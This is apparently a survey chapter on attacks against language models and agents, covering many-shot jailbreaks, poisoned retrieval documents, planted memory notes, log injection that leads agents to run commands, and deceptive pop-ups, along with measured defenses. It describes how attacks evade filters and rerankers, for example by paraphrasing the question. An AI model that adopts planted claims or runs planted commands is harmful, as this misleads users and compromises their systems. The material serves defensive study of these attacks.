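Doubling C makes the model look much safer in a test with five examples, but an attacker with a long enough context can offset this by adding more examples. Halving α squares the number of examples needed. A defense that has to work at any length must therefore bring α close to zero or raise K. If K were 2, for example, the typical probability could never exceed about 14%.

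Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training, whether by imitation of good answers or by reinforcement learning, raised C but left α about the same and caused no significant change in K. Training on harmless replies to attacks of up to ten examples had the same limited effect. Attacks on larger models in the Claude 2.0 family needed fewer examples, because these models had a higher α on many tasks. The same law also described learning on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, so a defense that blocked this kind of learning altogether could damage a useful ability.

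### Whether the content of the examples matters

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, concluded that the length of the context matters more than its content. They placed up to 128,000 tokens of different material before harmful requests to open models from the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families, all released in 2024. Length was the main factor in the attacks' success, whether the context held 128, 512 or 2,048 examples. On the Llama models, harmless questions and answers worked at least as well as harmful ones. Meaningless placeholder text and a single repeated example also worked.

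These results are less general than they appear. The test had only 50 requests, so each one counts for two percentage points, and the researchers kept only requests that models refused when given no examples. Success typically peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and rose again near the maximum length, a pattern that fits neither a power law nor a simple effect of length.

The instruction at the start of the prompt also contributed to the filler's effect. With a harmless instruction, the models mostly resisted until the context was nearly full. The comparisons of content all used an instruction meant to get around safety training, so they show that filler can weaken a model's resistance to an existing attack. They don't show that filler alone causes harmful answers.

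Length cannot explain the results of Anil and colleagues either, because examples from one narrow, unrelated topic failed in their tests while the same number of varied examples succeeded. Safety training may explain part of the disagreement. Before chat training, Llama-3.1-8B was more vulnerable to harmful examples than to harmless ones, and afterward it was more vulnerable to harmless ones. Meta had reported training Llama 3.1 against many-shot attacks, so harmful examples may have become much less effective while the weakness to long contexts remained. That would also fit the fact that long inputs make small models less accurate on ordinary tasks.

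### Wrong answers and lopsided ratings

The purchasing assistant is making an ordinary judgment, and its safety training does not forbid recommending Halvorsen. The closest large experiment is in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), which tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini on addition, multiplication and harder mathematics problems. The attacker filled one stretch of the prompt, which the model was told to ignore, with wrongly solved problems. In some versions every answer was 42, and in others each was the correct answer plus one or multiplied by seven.

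The wrong examples did change the models' answers, and longer attacks succeeded more often. For an attack of any given length, however, success fell toward zero as the model did more reasoning. (With very little reasoning, the "seven times" attack also failed, probably because the model could not work out the pattern it was supposed to copy.)

More reasoning did not help when the right response was debatable. On one set of harmful requests, reworded to sound less direct, many-example attacks succeeded up to 25% of the time, regardless of how long the model reasoned. The researchers attributed this to disagreement about which answers break the rules. Choosing a supplier falls somewhere between the two cases, because the assistant can check delivery dates as it would check a sum, but "more reliable" leaves some room for interpretation.

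Just a few examples can affect an AI judge's decisions. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, used Llama-3.1-8B to decide whether answers to questions about videos were acceptable. They kept the answers the same and changed the four graded examples in the judge's instructions. The table shows the share of 200 answers accepted in each of two question sets.

| Examples marked "yes" and "no" | NExT-QA | MSVD-QA |
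|---|---|---|
| 1 yes, 3 no | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 yes, 2 no (two versions) | 55.5% and 55.0% | 61.5% and 66.0% |
| 3 yes, 1 no | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human verdict | 56.5% | 63.5% |

A surplus of "yes" examples raised acceptance by 20 to 30 points above the human rate, but a surplus of "no" examples had almost no effect. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leaned toward "yes". If other judges lean the same way, Halvorsen would find it easier to raise its own score than to lower Northgate's.

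The evidence is thin because only one set of examples had a surplus of "yes", and that set also had a different mix of question types. In a separate test with a single example, one marked "yes" led to scores 5 to 7 points higher. No one seems to have published a test that gives a judge hundreds of false ratings.

### Who could use such an attack

The user is the most likely person to plant hundreds of examples, given the length and access required. The attacks on Claude 2.0 ran to nearly 70,000 tokens, and Anil and colleagues note that the basic version needed programming access to the model, because the ordinary chat applications did not let users insert an invented conversation history.

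Halvorsen has only one web page among twenty documents and is therefore in a much weaker position. A search program often passes on only an extract, so the model would receive all sixty made-up comparisons in the file only if the assistant loaded long files whole. An operator who builds a judge's examples from past ratings takes a different risk, because anyone who can submit ratings might then change the judge's decisions with a few of them.

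Examples in a retrieved document may also influence a model less than examples of its own behavior. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of harmful advice about finance or extreme sports and then asked it unrelated questions. When the advice appeared in documents, fewer than 1% of replies were harmful or otherwise misaligned. When the same advice appeared as examples of how the assistant answers, the rate was 30.0 percentage points higher for finance and 31.6 points higher for sports. Grok 4.1 showed a smaller gap, and several other recent models showed none.

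Documents became dangerous when the prompt also told the model to continue in their style, which raised the rate for financial advice from 0% to 68.0%. An attacker who controls only a document would have to put that instruction in the document as a command, which a filter can often recognize.

### Defenses

The simplest defenses add text to the prompt. Anil and colleagues tested this approach against an attack with 205 examples, which succeeded 61% of the time without a defense. Adding examples of refusals at the front lowered the success rate only to 54%, while adding a warning before and after the user's text lowered it to 2%.

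In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add one fixed example of a refused request after the user's final question. The table shows attack success rates on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests.

| Model | No defense | One refusal added |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% |
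| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% |

The paper labels these as results for 32 examples, but in its test of different lengths, the attack success rate for undefended Qwen2.5-7B was 22.0% with 32 examples and reached 39.5% only with more examples. The size of the improvement for that model is therefore uncertain. With the defense, the success rate stayed at or below 4.2% for all four models in the length test, up to 256 examples.

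The effect of a refusal depended mostly on where it was placed. On Llama-3.1-8B, the same refusal left the success rate at 58.0% at the start of the context and 42.5% in the middle. Placement probably also explains why the refusals tried by Anil and colleagues, which came first, did so little, while the warning that came partly at the end succeeded. Planted tasks also did the most damage at the end of the prompt.

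With a refusal placed just before the answer, Llama-3.1-8B refused 9.2% of harmless requests in one test, up from 9.0%, and scores on ordinary tasks hardly changed. Chen and colleagues explain this defense as a correction to the model's internal representation of the harmful question. That cannot be literally right for models in which each token attends only to earlier tokens, because text added after a question cannot alter what the model has already computed for it. The refusal must act later, when the answer begins.

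Training can protect models better than the first results suggested. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 conversations, including attacks with up to 65 examples followed by a proper reply. (Panickssery had also worked on the 2024 study.) When the prompt contained 48 examples of an assistant insulting the user, training raised the share of appropriate replies from 4% to 100%. On one set of harmful questions, it raised the share from 56% to 98%. The trained model learned a harmless task from examples as well as it had before training.

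This training lowered α, unlike the earlier attempt. Ackerman and Panickssery credit the variety of their training data, which included attacks with both real and imitation turn labels. Their longer attacks may also have helped. Without any training, stripping the real labels from a user's text was enough to stop the attack on three of the four sets, but on the fourth, the insults, it raised the share of appropriate replies only to between 27% and 46%. Even with training, α did not reach zero on every set. On one set, the researchers project that the trained model would begin to fail at around 256 examples, about four times what its context can hold.

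Providers now also block such prompts before the model answers. When *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) tested 256-example attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, none of the 80 attacks succeeded, because OpenAI's filters rejected the prompts as related to cyberattacks or biological threats. The test therefore did not measure how the model itself would have responded. Filters for dangerous subjects are also not designed to block a prompt containing sixty polite but false comparisons of valve suppliers.

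## Experiments with poisoned documents in retrieval systems

An attacker who controls one web page has no room for hundreds of examples, but a few false sentences may be enough to change a model's judgment. The search program must first retrieve those sentences, so experiments with poisoned documents test both the search program and the model.

### From question to answer

A typical retrieval system works in four steps:

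1. An embedding model converts every stored passage into a list of several hundred numbers, called an embedding, and later does the same with the question. Its training gives texts with similar meanings similar lists.
2. The search program compares the question's list with each passage's list, often by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results. If the buyer's question became (3, 1), a delivery report at (2, 1) would score 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7, and the canteen menu at (0, 2) would score 2.
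3. Many systems then send the best candidates, perhaps a hundred, to a reranker. This slower model processes the question and a passage together, so its score can depend on how the words of one relate to the words of the other.
4. The language model receives the few passages with the highest scores and writes an answer.

A planted document succeeds only if the search retrieves it and the model then adopts its claim. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) report these two steps separately in *AdversarialCoT*. In one of their tests, the search returned the planted document for 90% of the questions, and the model gave the attacker's answer to 74.4% of those, so the overall success rate was 67% (0.90 × 0.744).

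If Halvorsen's page reached the model for only 30% of the ways buyers phrase their question, an equally persuasive text would succeed 0.30 × 0.744 = 22% of the time. A success rate measured after retrieval can therefore greatly overstate the danger. With several planted documents, the model's response also depends on how many of them reach it, so multiplying two rates is no longer enough to calculate overall success.

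### Five planted documents

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025), presented at the USENIX Security conference, reports the best-known experiment of this kind. The attacker knows the question in advance but cannot see the stored texts or query the language model. In the harder version, the attacker also knows nothing about the search program. For each question, the attacker plants five short documents. Each repeats the question so that the search retrieves it, then asserts a false answer in about thirty words.

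The researchers used 100 questions from each of three public question sets and searched the full collections that come with them: 2.7 million passages for Natural Questions, 5.2 million for HotpotQA and 8.8 million for MS MARCO, which consists of web pages found through Bing. Across eight models, including GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, the harder version of the attack succeeded on 88 to 97% of the Natural Questions items, 93 to 99% of the HotpotQA items and 89 to 96% of the MS MARCO items. These rates cover both steps of the attack, getting the poisoned text retrieved and getting the model to give the false answer. They slightly overstate its success because they count any response that contains the false answer. When the researchers checked GPT-4's responses to Natural Questions by hand, the rate fell from 97% to 92%.

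Zou and colleagues also tested other kinds of planted text, and the results show what each gate contributes. The table gives the results for PaLM 2 on Natural Questions, where the model received five passages.

| Planted text | Share of the five places it filled | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| The false passage alone | 48% | 69% |
| The question within a command to give the false answer | 73% | 62% |
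| The question followed by the false passage | 96% | 97% |

The text in the first row is retrieved every time but gives the model no answer to adopt. The last row is the full attack, and its second column helps explain the result. The attacker planted five documents and the system retrieved five, so the model rarely received a passage the attacker hadn't planted. When the system retrieved fifty passages, only about a tenth were planted, and the attack succeeded 41% of the time in one such test.

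That is still a large effect for a tenth of the context. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) offers an explanation: the attack works when the planted texts outnumber the retrieved texts that give the correct answer. Most of fifty retrieved passages may be on the right subject without answering the question, so five planted ones can outnumber those that give the correct answer. Results from Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, fit this account. With fifty passages retrieved and no defense, one planted document of this type never succeeded, while five succeeded on 66% of questions.

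The attack also worked on more elaborate systems. It succeeded on 94 to 100% of questions to a chatbot that searched 21 million passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and on 52 to 72% of questions to an agent that could search several times. Self-RAG and CRAG, two designs that check whether retrieved passages are relevant, lowered the success rate only to 73 to 87%, because the planted passages are relevant.

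### One planted document

Five documents that make the same false claim are easier to notice than one. In *One Shot Dominance*, Chang, Li and colleagues criticize earlier attacks for needing several documents or working only on simple questions, and propose an attack called AuthChain that plants only one document. *Practical Poisoning Attacks* has a similar aim, and its attack, CorruptRAG, presents the correct answer as out of date. In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) extend that idea by adding an invented account of why the answer changed and a list of institutions that supposedly agree.

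Lu and colleagues compared these attacks on four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using one document per question. The attacker knew the question but neither the model nor the search program. The table shows the range of success rates across the four models, in percent, for both gates together.

| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, cut to one document | 30–46 | 22–46 | 34–43 |
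| CorruptRAG, fixed template | 47–58 | 39–49 | 28–45 |
| CorruptRAG, reworded by a model | 73–77 | 55–63 | 58–62 |
| AuthChain | 80–83 | 67–70 | 53–61 |
| ToxicRAG | 86–91 | 74–80 | 61–63 |

The first two columns are a weak test of the search, because Lu and colleagues searched only the passages linked to their 100 questions rather than the full collections. That left 115 to 127 honest passages for Natural Questions and 200 for HotpotQA. They then added 100 planted documents, which made up nearly half of the Natural Questions store. Unsurprisingly, at least one planted document reached the model for practically every question.

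Attacks were harder on the MS MARCO store, which held 9,139 genuine passages. With ToxicRAG, a planted document reached the model for 66% of the questions, and the attack succeeded on 61 to 63%. The model must therefore have adopted the false answer more than nine times out of ten when it received the document, and most failures occurred because the search did not retrieve it. The single PoisonedRAG document reached the model for 88% of the questions, but the attack succeeded on at most 43%, so the model often received the document without adopting the false answer.

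Small differences between the attacks mean little, because each figure comes from one run and the runs may have used different questions. In a separate test with the same stated settings, ToxicRAG succeeded against Llama-3-8B on Natural Questions 71% of the time, compared with 88% in the main results.

The attacker in *AdversarialCoT* has much more access. It can question the target system, see the model's reasoning, its answer and the list of retrieved documents, and then revise the planted document up to three times. The document imitates how the model reasons from evidence to a conclusion. Song and colleagues used 100 questions from each of the same three sets and passed five documents to the model. The table shows their MS MARCO results in percent.

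| Model | Version of the document | Retrieved | Adopted once retrieved | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | First draft | 73 | 47.9 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Revised | 90 | 74.4 | 67 |
| Qwen3 | First draft | 76 | 52.6 | 40 |
| Qwen3 | Revised | 91 | 78.0 | 71 |
| GLM4.5 | First draft | 75 | 38.7 | 29 |
| GLM4.5 | Revised | 92 | 56.5 | 59 |

Revising the documents improved both retrieval and persuasion, but persuasion improved more. The last row contains an error, since 92% of 56.5% is 52%, not 59%. On the other two question sets, the revised documents succeeded on 52 to 80% of questions.

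Song and colleagues also tested older attacks on Qwen2.5-7B and on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to reason. A planted command succeeded on 65% of questions with the first model and 32% with the second, while a PoisonedRAG document succeeded on 58% and 51%. So reasoning seems to have protected the model from commands much more than from false information.

### Rerankers under attack

None of the systems in these tests had a reranker. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, added one that cut a hundred candidates to five. They had trained it on ordinary questions and documents, with no examples of attacks. The table shows success rates for both gates with Llama-3-8B, using 500 questions from Natural Questions and five planted documents per question.

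| Attack | No reranker | With reranker |
|---|---|---|
| Planted command | 67.2% | 2.4% |
| PoisonedRAG | 72.6% | 34.8% |
| CorruptRAG, fixed template | 85.8% | 3.0% |
| CorruptRAG, reworded by a model | 85.0% | 27.2% |
| New attack, reranker unknown to the attacker | 91.8% | 63.0% |
| New attack, reranker known to the attacker | 82.2% | 72.2% |

The older attacks rely on repeating the question, which raises a passage's score in embedding search. A reranker can detect that the repeated question doesn't fit the text around it. Yang and colleagues also describe adding the question to every candidate before reranking, so that planted documents lose this advantage. Some of the protection may come from that step, which an operator could copy with almost no effort.

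The new attack uses a planted text that reads like a focused encyclopedia entry. An attacker who has the reranker's parameters can also change about 1% of the characters to raise the text's score. On HotpotQA, documents tuned to one reranker succeeded on 72.8% of questions with that reranker and still succeeded on 65.8% with another. With only one planted document, the attack succeeded on 58.6% of Natural Questions items and 31.6% of MS MARCO items.

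Even without an attack, this system with the reranker answered only 37.4% of the Natural Questions items correctly, and the strongest attack lowered that to 10.4%. Many of the attack's successes therefore replaced one wrong answer with another. These still serve an attacker who wants a particular answer, but the 72% success rate overstates the harm to users.

### How far the experiments resemble real attacks

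In these tests, the attacker knows the exact question. Rewording it helps the defender only a little. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase the questions before the search, the attack's success rate fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS MARCO. But a rephrased question still has the same answer. If a buyer asked something more specific, such as which supplier handles urgent orders better, a page written for the general question might not be retrieved or might not determine the model's answer.

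Some attackers target a whole range of future questions, or try to extract unknown records, without predicting a specific question. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* by Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), 31 of 64 attack studies are of this kind, but only 2 of the 56 defense studies address such attacks. Xu, Zhang and colleagues picked these works from 552 that met their criteria, so the proportions partly reflect their choices.

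The benchmark answers are also short facts, such as the name of an actor. This makes success easy to count, but it leaves out comparisons like the choice between Northgate and Halvorsen. A false report about Northgate's export license could decide that choice without mentioning Halvorsen. But the report might have less effect than a false answer to a factual question, because the model would weigh it against other considerations.

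The most important difference between stores is who can write to them. Anyone can edit most of Wikipedia, and Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of the articles in copies collected by others. Only an employee or someone with a stolen account can poison a company's private store. Halvorsen can publish whatever it likes on the open web, but a search engine may rank pages by a site's reputation as well as by how closely the text matches the question.

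None of these experiments measures that last obstacle. Zou and colleagues worked with saved collections, and Lu and colleagues state that they submitted no poisoned document to a public search engine. The most realistic source in any of the tests was the 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which had no editors who could remove the planted text. The strongest models tested, including DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and GLM4.5, date from 2025. Newer models may be better at spotting a claim that contradicts what they learned in training, but their training would not have covered a factory's delivery records.

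### Answering from each passage separately

One defense has the model answer from each passage separately and then chooses the final answer by vote. A planted passage can then change only one vote and cannot affect how the model interprets the other passages.

Suppose the system retrieves ten passages, of which seven contain the right answer and three contain nothing useful. In the worst case for the defender, every planted passage replaces a correct one.

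| Correct passages displaced | Votes for the right answer | Votes for the false answer | No vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The vote still gives the right answer when three correct passages are displaced, but not when four are. More generally, it gives the right answer as long as the attacker displaces fewer than half of the correct passages. If the planted passages displaced the three useless ones first, four planted passages would still lose by six votes to four, and five would produce a tie.

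The purchasing assistant has much less protection, because only two of its twenty documents are delivery records. Two planted pages that replaced irrelevant documents would tie the vote, and a third would give the attacker a majority. Voting works best when many independent sources repeat a fact, which is rarely true of the facts a buyer needs to compare two suppliers.

RobustRAG, from 2024, is the best-known system of this type. It answers from each passage separately, then keeps the keywords that appear in enough of the answers. Its designers can also prove that an answer will hold if the attacker controls no more than a certain number of passages. Two later studies tested it on Natural Questions and got very different results. The table also includes TrustRAG, which filters passages by how trustworthy they appear.

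| Test | Planted passages that reached the model, on average | No defense | RobustRAG | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munir and colleagues, PoisonedRAG | 5 of 50 | 67.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Yang and colleagues, PoisonedRAG with reranker | 1.2 of 5 | 34.8% | 28.8% | 21.8% |
| Yang and colleagues, new attack with reranker | 4.2 of 5 | 72.2% | 69.2% | 48.0% |

The second column probably explains most of the difference, since five votes out of fifty rarely win and four out of five nearly always do. The average of 1.2 in the middle row is harder to interpret because it may combine many questions with no planted passage and some with three or more. An operator who uses voting should therefore retrieve many passages, although longer contexts cause problems of their own when the model reads the passages together.

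Voting is slow because the model has to produce an answer for every passage. In tests by Yang and colleagues, RobustRAG took about 15 seconds per question, compared with 2 seconds for the undefended system. Voting can also lose answers that depend on combining passages. On HotpotQA, Munir and colleagues measured only 5% accuracy with RobustRAG under attack. In a smaller rerun, accuracy was 66.7% with a different voting threshold and 53.3% with the original one. They could not explain why the original threshold gave such different results in the two runs. They also used a simplified version of RobustRAG, so their results don't give a firm estimate of how much it reduces accuracy.

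### Filtering by similarity

A filter tries to remove planted passages before the model answers. TRIS combines three of them:

- The first converts the retrieved passages with a second embedding model, sorts them into three groups by similarity and keeps the largest group.
- The second discards any passage whose opening closely repeats the question.
- The third asks a language model to answer the question from memory and discards passages that clearly contradict its answer.

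With the first two filters on and fifty passages retrieved, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA, and from 64% to 4% on MS MARCO. Accuracy on the attacked questions rose to between 58% and 76%. The filters took about 12 milliseconds per question.

Nearly all of this protection came from the second filter, which on its own lowered the attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 67% to 4%. An attacker can easily evade this filter by paraphrasing the question at the start of each document. With this change, an average of 4.97 of the five documents still reached the top fifty, and the second filter caught almost none of them. The attack then succeeded on 32% of Natural Questions against the first two filters, compared with 45% without any defense. Adding the third filter reduced this to 15% but took an extra 16 to 19 seconds per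 question.

The filters have other limits. The second would discard an honest FAQ page that began with the buyer's exact words. The third works only if the model can already answer the question correctly. It returned no judgment on ten questions about events after the model's training, and the same would probably happen with Northgate's delivery times. When the system retrieved only five passages, attacks still succeeded on 85 to 93% of questions. Munir and colleagues blame the difficulty of grouping so few passages, but five planted documents could also have filled most of the places and formed the largest group. The researchers did not test an attacker who knows which second embedding model the defender uses.

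### Filtering by influence or attention

Another type of filter looks for passages that have an unusual effect inside the model. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, which calculates how strongly each word in the retrieved passages affects the probability of a standard opening such as "Yes, the answer is:". TRACE raises an alarm if the same influential words recur in several passages. These words often include the attacker's chosen answer. A check takes about one second with Llama-3.1-8B and nine seconds with Qwen-3.5-4B.

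On its most sensitive setting, TRACE detected more than 90% of PoisonedRAG attacks with nearly every model. The low false-alarm rates in the paper come from a stricter setting. On an intermediate setting, TRACE detected about 88% of attacks and raised a false alarm on about 13% of ordinary questions. If one question in a thousand were under attack, an operator would face around 130 false alarms for each attack.

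The main difficulty for TRACE is that honest sources also agree with each other. In 17 sets of passages where at least three honest sources supported the right answer, the false-alarm rate was 39%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that TRACE detects agreement but does not determine whether it is malicious. A single planted document, as in ToxicRAG, produces no such agreement, so it should escape detection.

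An attention-based filter would discard passages that receive an unusually large share of the model's attention. It has a similar problem, because a passage containing the right answer should also receive a large share. The filter could also miss passages that influence the answer indirectly. An attacker who knows about the filter could spread a false claim over several passages so that none stands out.

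### Checking where a document came from

Provenance checks assess a passage by its source instead of its wording. The factory could record who supplied each document and accept claims about punctuality only from its own delivery system. Halvorsen's page might then provide a price or a telephone number, but better writing would not help it influence the comparison.

With this protection, the assistant would ignore accurate outside reports about a supplier the factory has never used, and somebody would have to maintain the rules about which sources count as evidence for which claims. A dishonest employee or a stolen account could still add false records. Researchers have done little work on defenses at this stage. Xu and colleagues classify 42 attacks that plant content before retrieval, but only four defenses that mainly protect the store itself, through measures such as provenance checks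 and removal of bad documents.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

If the system still gives a false answer, an operator can try to find the passage responsible. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) does this by splitting the passages into groups and measuring how much each group raises the probability of that answer, alone and in combination with others. It keeps the five groups with the largest effect, splits each in half and repeats until each group holds a single passage.

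When PoisonedRAG had planted five of the fifty retrieved passages, TracLLM found 89% of them on Natural Questions, 80% on HotpotQA and 79% on MS MARCO. In a test with three planted passages per question, deleting the five passages that TracLLM selected cut the attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 50% to 7%. The false answer appeared 5% of the time even without an attack.

Tracing took 96 to 144 seconds per answer, which is acceptable for an investigation but too slow for checking every reply. A much simpler method measures how probable the answer becomes when the model sees each passage alone. It found 87% of the planted passages on Natural Questions in 1.8 seconds. TracLLM's advantage was greater in harder cases. It found 92% with a single planted passage, compared with 78% for the simple method, and 91% compared with 36% when two planted passages had to work together. But TracLLM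 always selects five passages in these tests, so when only one was planted, at least four of the five were not, and a person has to check them before deleting anything.

Asking a model to name its sources takes even fewer resources but is less reliable. GPT-4o identified 88% of the planted passages on Natural Questions, but only 50% when those passages included an instruction not to cite them.

Wang and colleagues tested TracLLM on 13 attacks but not on one designed to evade it. They rely instead on a theorem that TracLLM will find the responsible passages if the answer appears exactly when all of them are present, or exactly when at least one is. Under either condition, an attacker could not make a passage effective without also making it traceable. A real model may not meet either condition, especially when genuine and planted passages conflict and small changes to the context can change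 the answer. Tracing also starts only after someone has noticed a wrong answer. A buyer who orders from Halvorsen and never learns that Northgate would have delivered sooner has no reason to investigate.

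## Experiments on agents that read memories, logs and web pages

A buyer can check the purchasing assistant's recommendation before ordering, but if the assistant places orders itself, nobody may notice a bad choice until the valves arrive late. An agent's context also grows with each step as it adds web pages, tool replies or its own notes, and any wrong conclusion it draws from a misleading page becomes input for later steps. In NoisyBench, agents with tools did worse on noisy inputs than the same models without tools. Some actions also cannot be undone, such as sending an e-mail that tells Halvorsen the highest price the factory would accept.

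### How small risks add up

If an agent has an independent 1% chance of making a mistake at each of 50 steps, its chance of making at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. With a 0.1% chance per step, it would be about 5%.

Real steps are probably not independent, because some tasks involve a misleading page and others don't. If half of all tasks carry a 2% risk of error at each step and the other half carry none, the average is still 1% per step, but only 32% of tasks include an error, rather than 39%. Errors that cause further errors make it harder for the agent to recover, but they don't change the 39%, which depends only on whether a first error occurs. An agent that notices its errors could recover from many of them, so 39% is not the share of tasks that fail.

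VentureBeat reports that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6%. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached that level after eight. Attacks probably succeeded quickly in some scenarios and nearly always failed in others.

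### Planted memories

Many assistants save notes from past conversations and search them when a new question arrives. In *ER-MIA*, Piehl, Xi and colleagues (2026) attacked two such systems, Mem0 and A-mem. Both turn notes into embeddings and give the model the ten that most closely match the question. The attacker cannot see the notes or the model and can add text to the memory only through ordinary conversation. The test questions came from LoCoMo, a collection of long conversations spread over many sessions.

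The researchers tried two approaches. In one, the attacker knows the question in advance and plants a single note that repeats it and gives a false answer. In the other, the attacker doesn't know future questions and makes altered versions of existing notes. Some of these contradict the original, and others command the model to deny that anything is known about the subject. The table shows how much each attack lowered the average F1 score, as a percentage of the score without an attack.

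| Model and memory system | One false answer per question | Contradictions | Commands to deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, A-mem | 40 | 10 | 27 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Mem0 | 44 | 50 | 72 |
| Gemma 3 27B, A-mem | 47 | 2 | 22 |
| Gemma 3 27B, Mem0 | 48 | 50 | 67 |
| gpt-oss-20b, A-mem | 48 | 2 | 5 |
| gpt-oss-20b, Mem0 | 52 | 51 | 69 |

With A-mem, commands and contradictions hardly affected gpt-oss-20b, but false answers cut its score by almost half. Resistance to commands is therefore weak evidence of resistance to a false claim that fits the question.

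Every attack did serious damage with Mem0. Even copies of notes with the words shuffled lowered Llama's score by 38%, compared with 6% for A-mem. A shuffled note makes no false claim, so the damage may have happened in Mem0's store. Mem0 uses a language model to decide whether to add, change or delete notes, and Piehl and colleagues suggest that it may alter or delete correct ones this way. Passing 30 notes to the model instead of ten did not restore the scores in any of the four attacks they tested this way, so the planted notes had not simply crowded out the correct ones.

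In the paper's example, a correct note dates a shop owner's advertising campaign to January 29, 2023, and a planted note contains an instruction to always answer that there was no campaign. The model received both notes and replied that it had no information about a campaign.

The systems tested were weak. Llama with Mem0 had an average F1 of only 23.6 before any attack, and the largest model had 27 billion parameters. When two notes contradict each other, a model may also have no way to determine which is right, although a better model might report the conflict.

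Halvorsen could use this attack only if the assistant saved notes from outsiders' messages. Suppose a Halvorsen salesperson writes that Northgate missed its spring deliveries, and the assistant saves the claim without its source. Months later, the note would look like the factory's own knowledge.

### Logs that attackers help to write

Security logs raise a similar problem because they record what outsiders send to a company's computers. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) points out that an attacker who puts text in a request knows the system will log it. When a language model later reads the log to look for attacks, it also reads the attacker's text.

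*Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, July 2026) tested three commercial models on 12,847 log entries, of which 2,569 contained planted text. The planted text was meant to hide activity, raise false alarms, extract information or take over the model's output. Without special defenses, the attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average and up to 88.2%. Attacks that split the planted text across several entries, so that a filter checking one entry at a time would miss it, succeeded 76.4% of the time.

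The researchers then combined input filters, stricter prompts and checks on the output. Together, these defenses removed 90.4% of successful attacks and left 8.4% residual vulnerability. The 8.4% seems to be the remaining success rate, since cutting a success rate of about 88% by 90.4% leaves roughly that much. If attempts were independent and each had an 8.4% chance of success, an attacker who made twelve would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

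Manipulation can do more harm when the model can also run commands. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models as debugging agents that read cloud logs and carried out repairs. The logs contained 32 different attacks, each tried five times per model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran the planted command word for word, while Llama 3.3 70B did so in 86.2% of trials. When told not to carry out any fixes, most models never did so, but Llama still ran the command in 30.0% of trials. Six of the eight models could be led to download a program from the internet and run it, which could give the attacker control of the machine.

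All of these attacks used planted commands. A factory that lets suppliers confirm their own deliveries has a simpler weakness, because a supplier such as Halvorsen could record a late delivery as on time.

### Pop-ups and changing screens

A computer-using agent looks at a screenshot, chooses a click or keystroke, and looks again. In *AgentHijack*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026) disrupted this process with nine everyday problems, such as pop-ups, subtitles and accidental clicks. They added each problem to the 369 desktop tasks in OSWorld, an existing test.

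Pop-ups lowered the success rate of UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model built to operate graphical interfaces, from 24.2% to 10.3%. Subtitles lowered it only to 22.8%. The agent sometimes clicked on a pop-up even when the button it needed was visible. After an accidental click opened a menu, the agent tended to treat the menu as the result of its own last action and continue from there, so one disturbance could affect later steps.

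Several general models scored so low without pop-ups that their losses mean little. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, fell from 4.2% to 1.4% when pop-ups were added. The agents also had only 10 or 15 steps per task (the paper gives both numbers), so the steps used to close pop-ups may explain some failures.

Sun and colleagues improved the small model by training it on disturbed screens and adding a second model that describes each change on the screen. Its success rate rose to 21.5% with pop-ups and from 24.2% to 27.8% on clean screens. The 128 training tasks came from the same benchmark, so the gains on unfamiliar tasks may be smaller.

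A pop-up can also deceive an agent without obstructing it. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) describes a test in which a language model writes each pop-up to match what is on the screen. Each pop-up has one button that accepts the misleading message and another that rejects it, and both close the window. The attack counts as successful only if the agent accepts. This is a better measure of manipulation than a fall in completed tasks, because an agent can reject the message and still fail the task by running out of steps.

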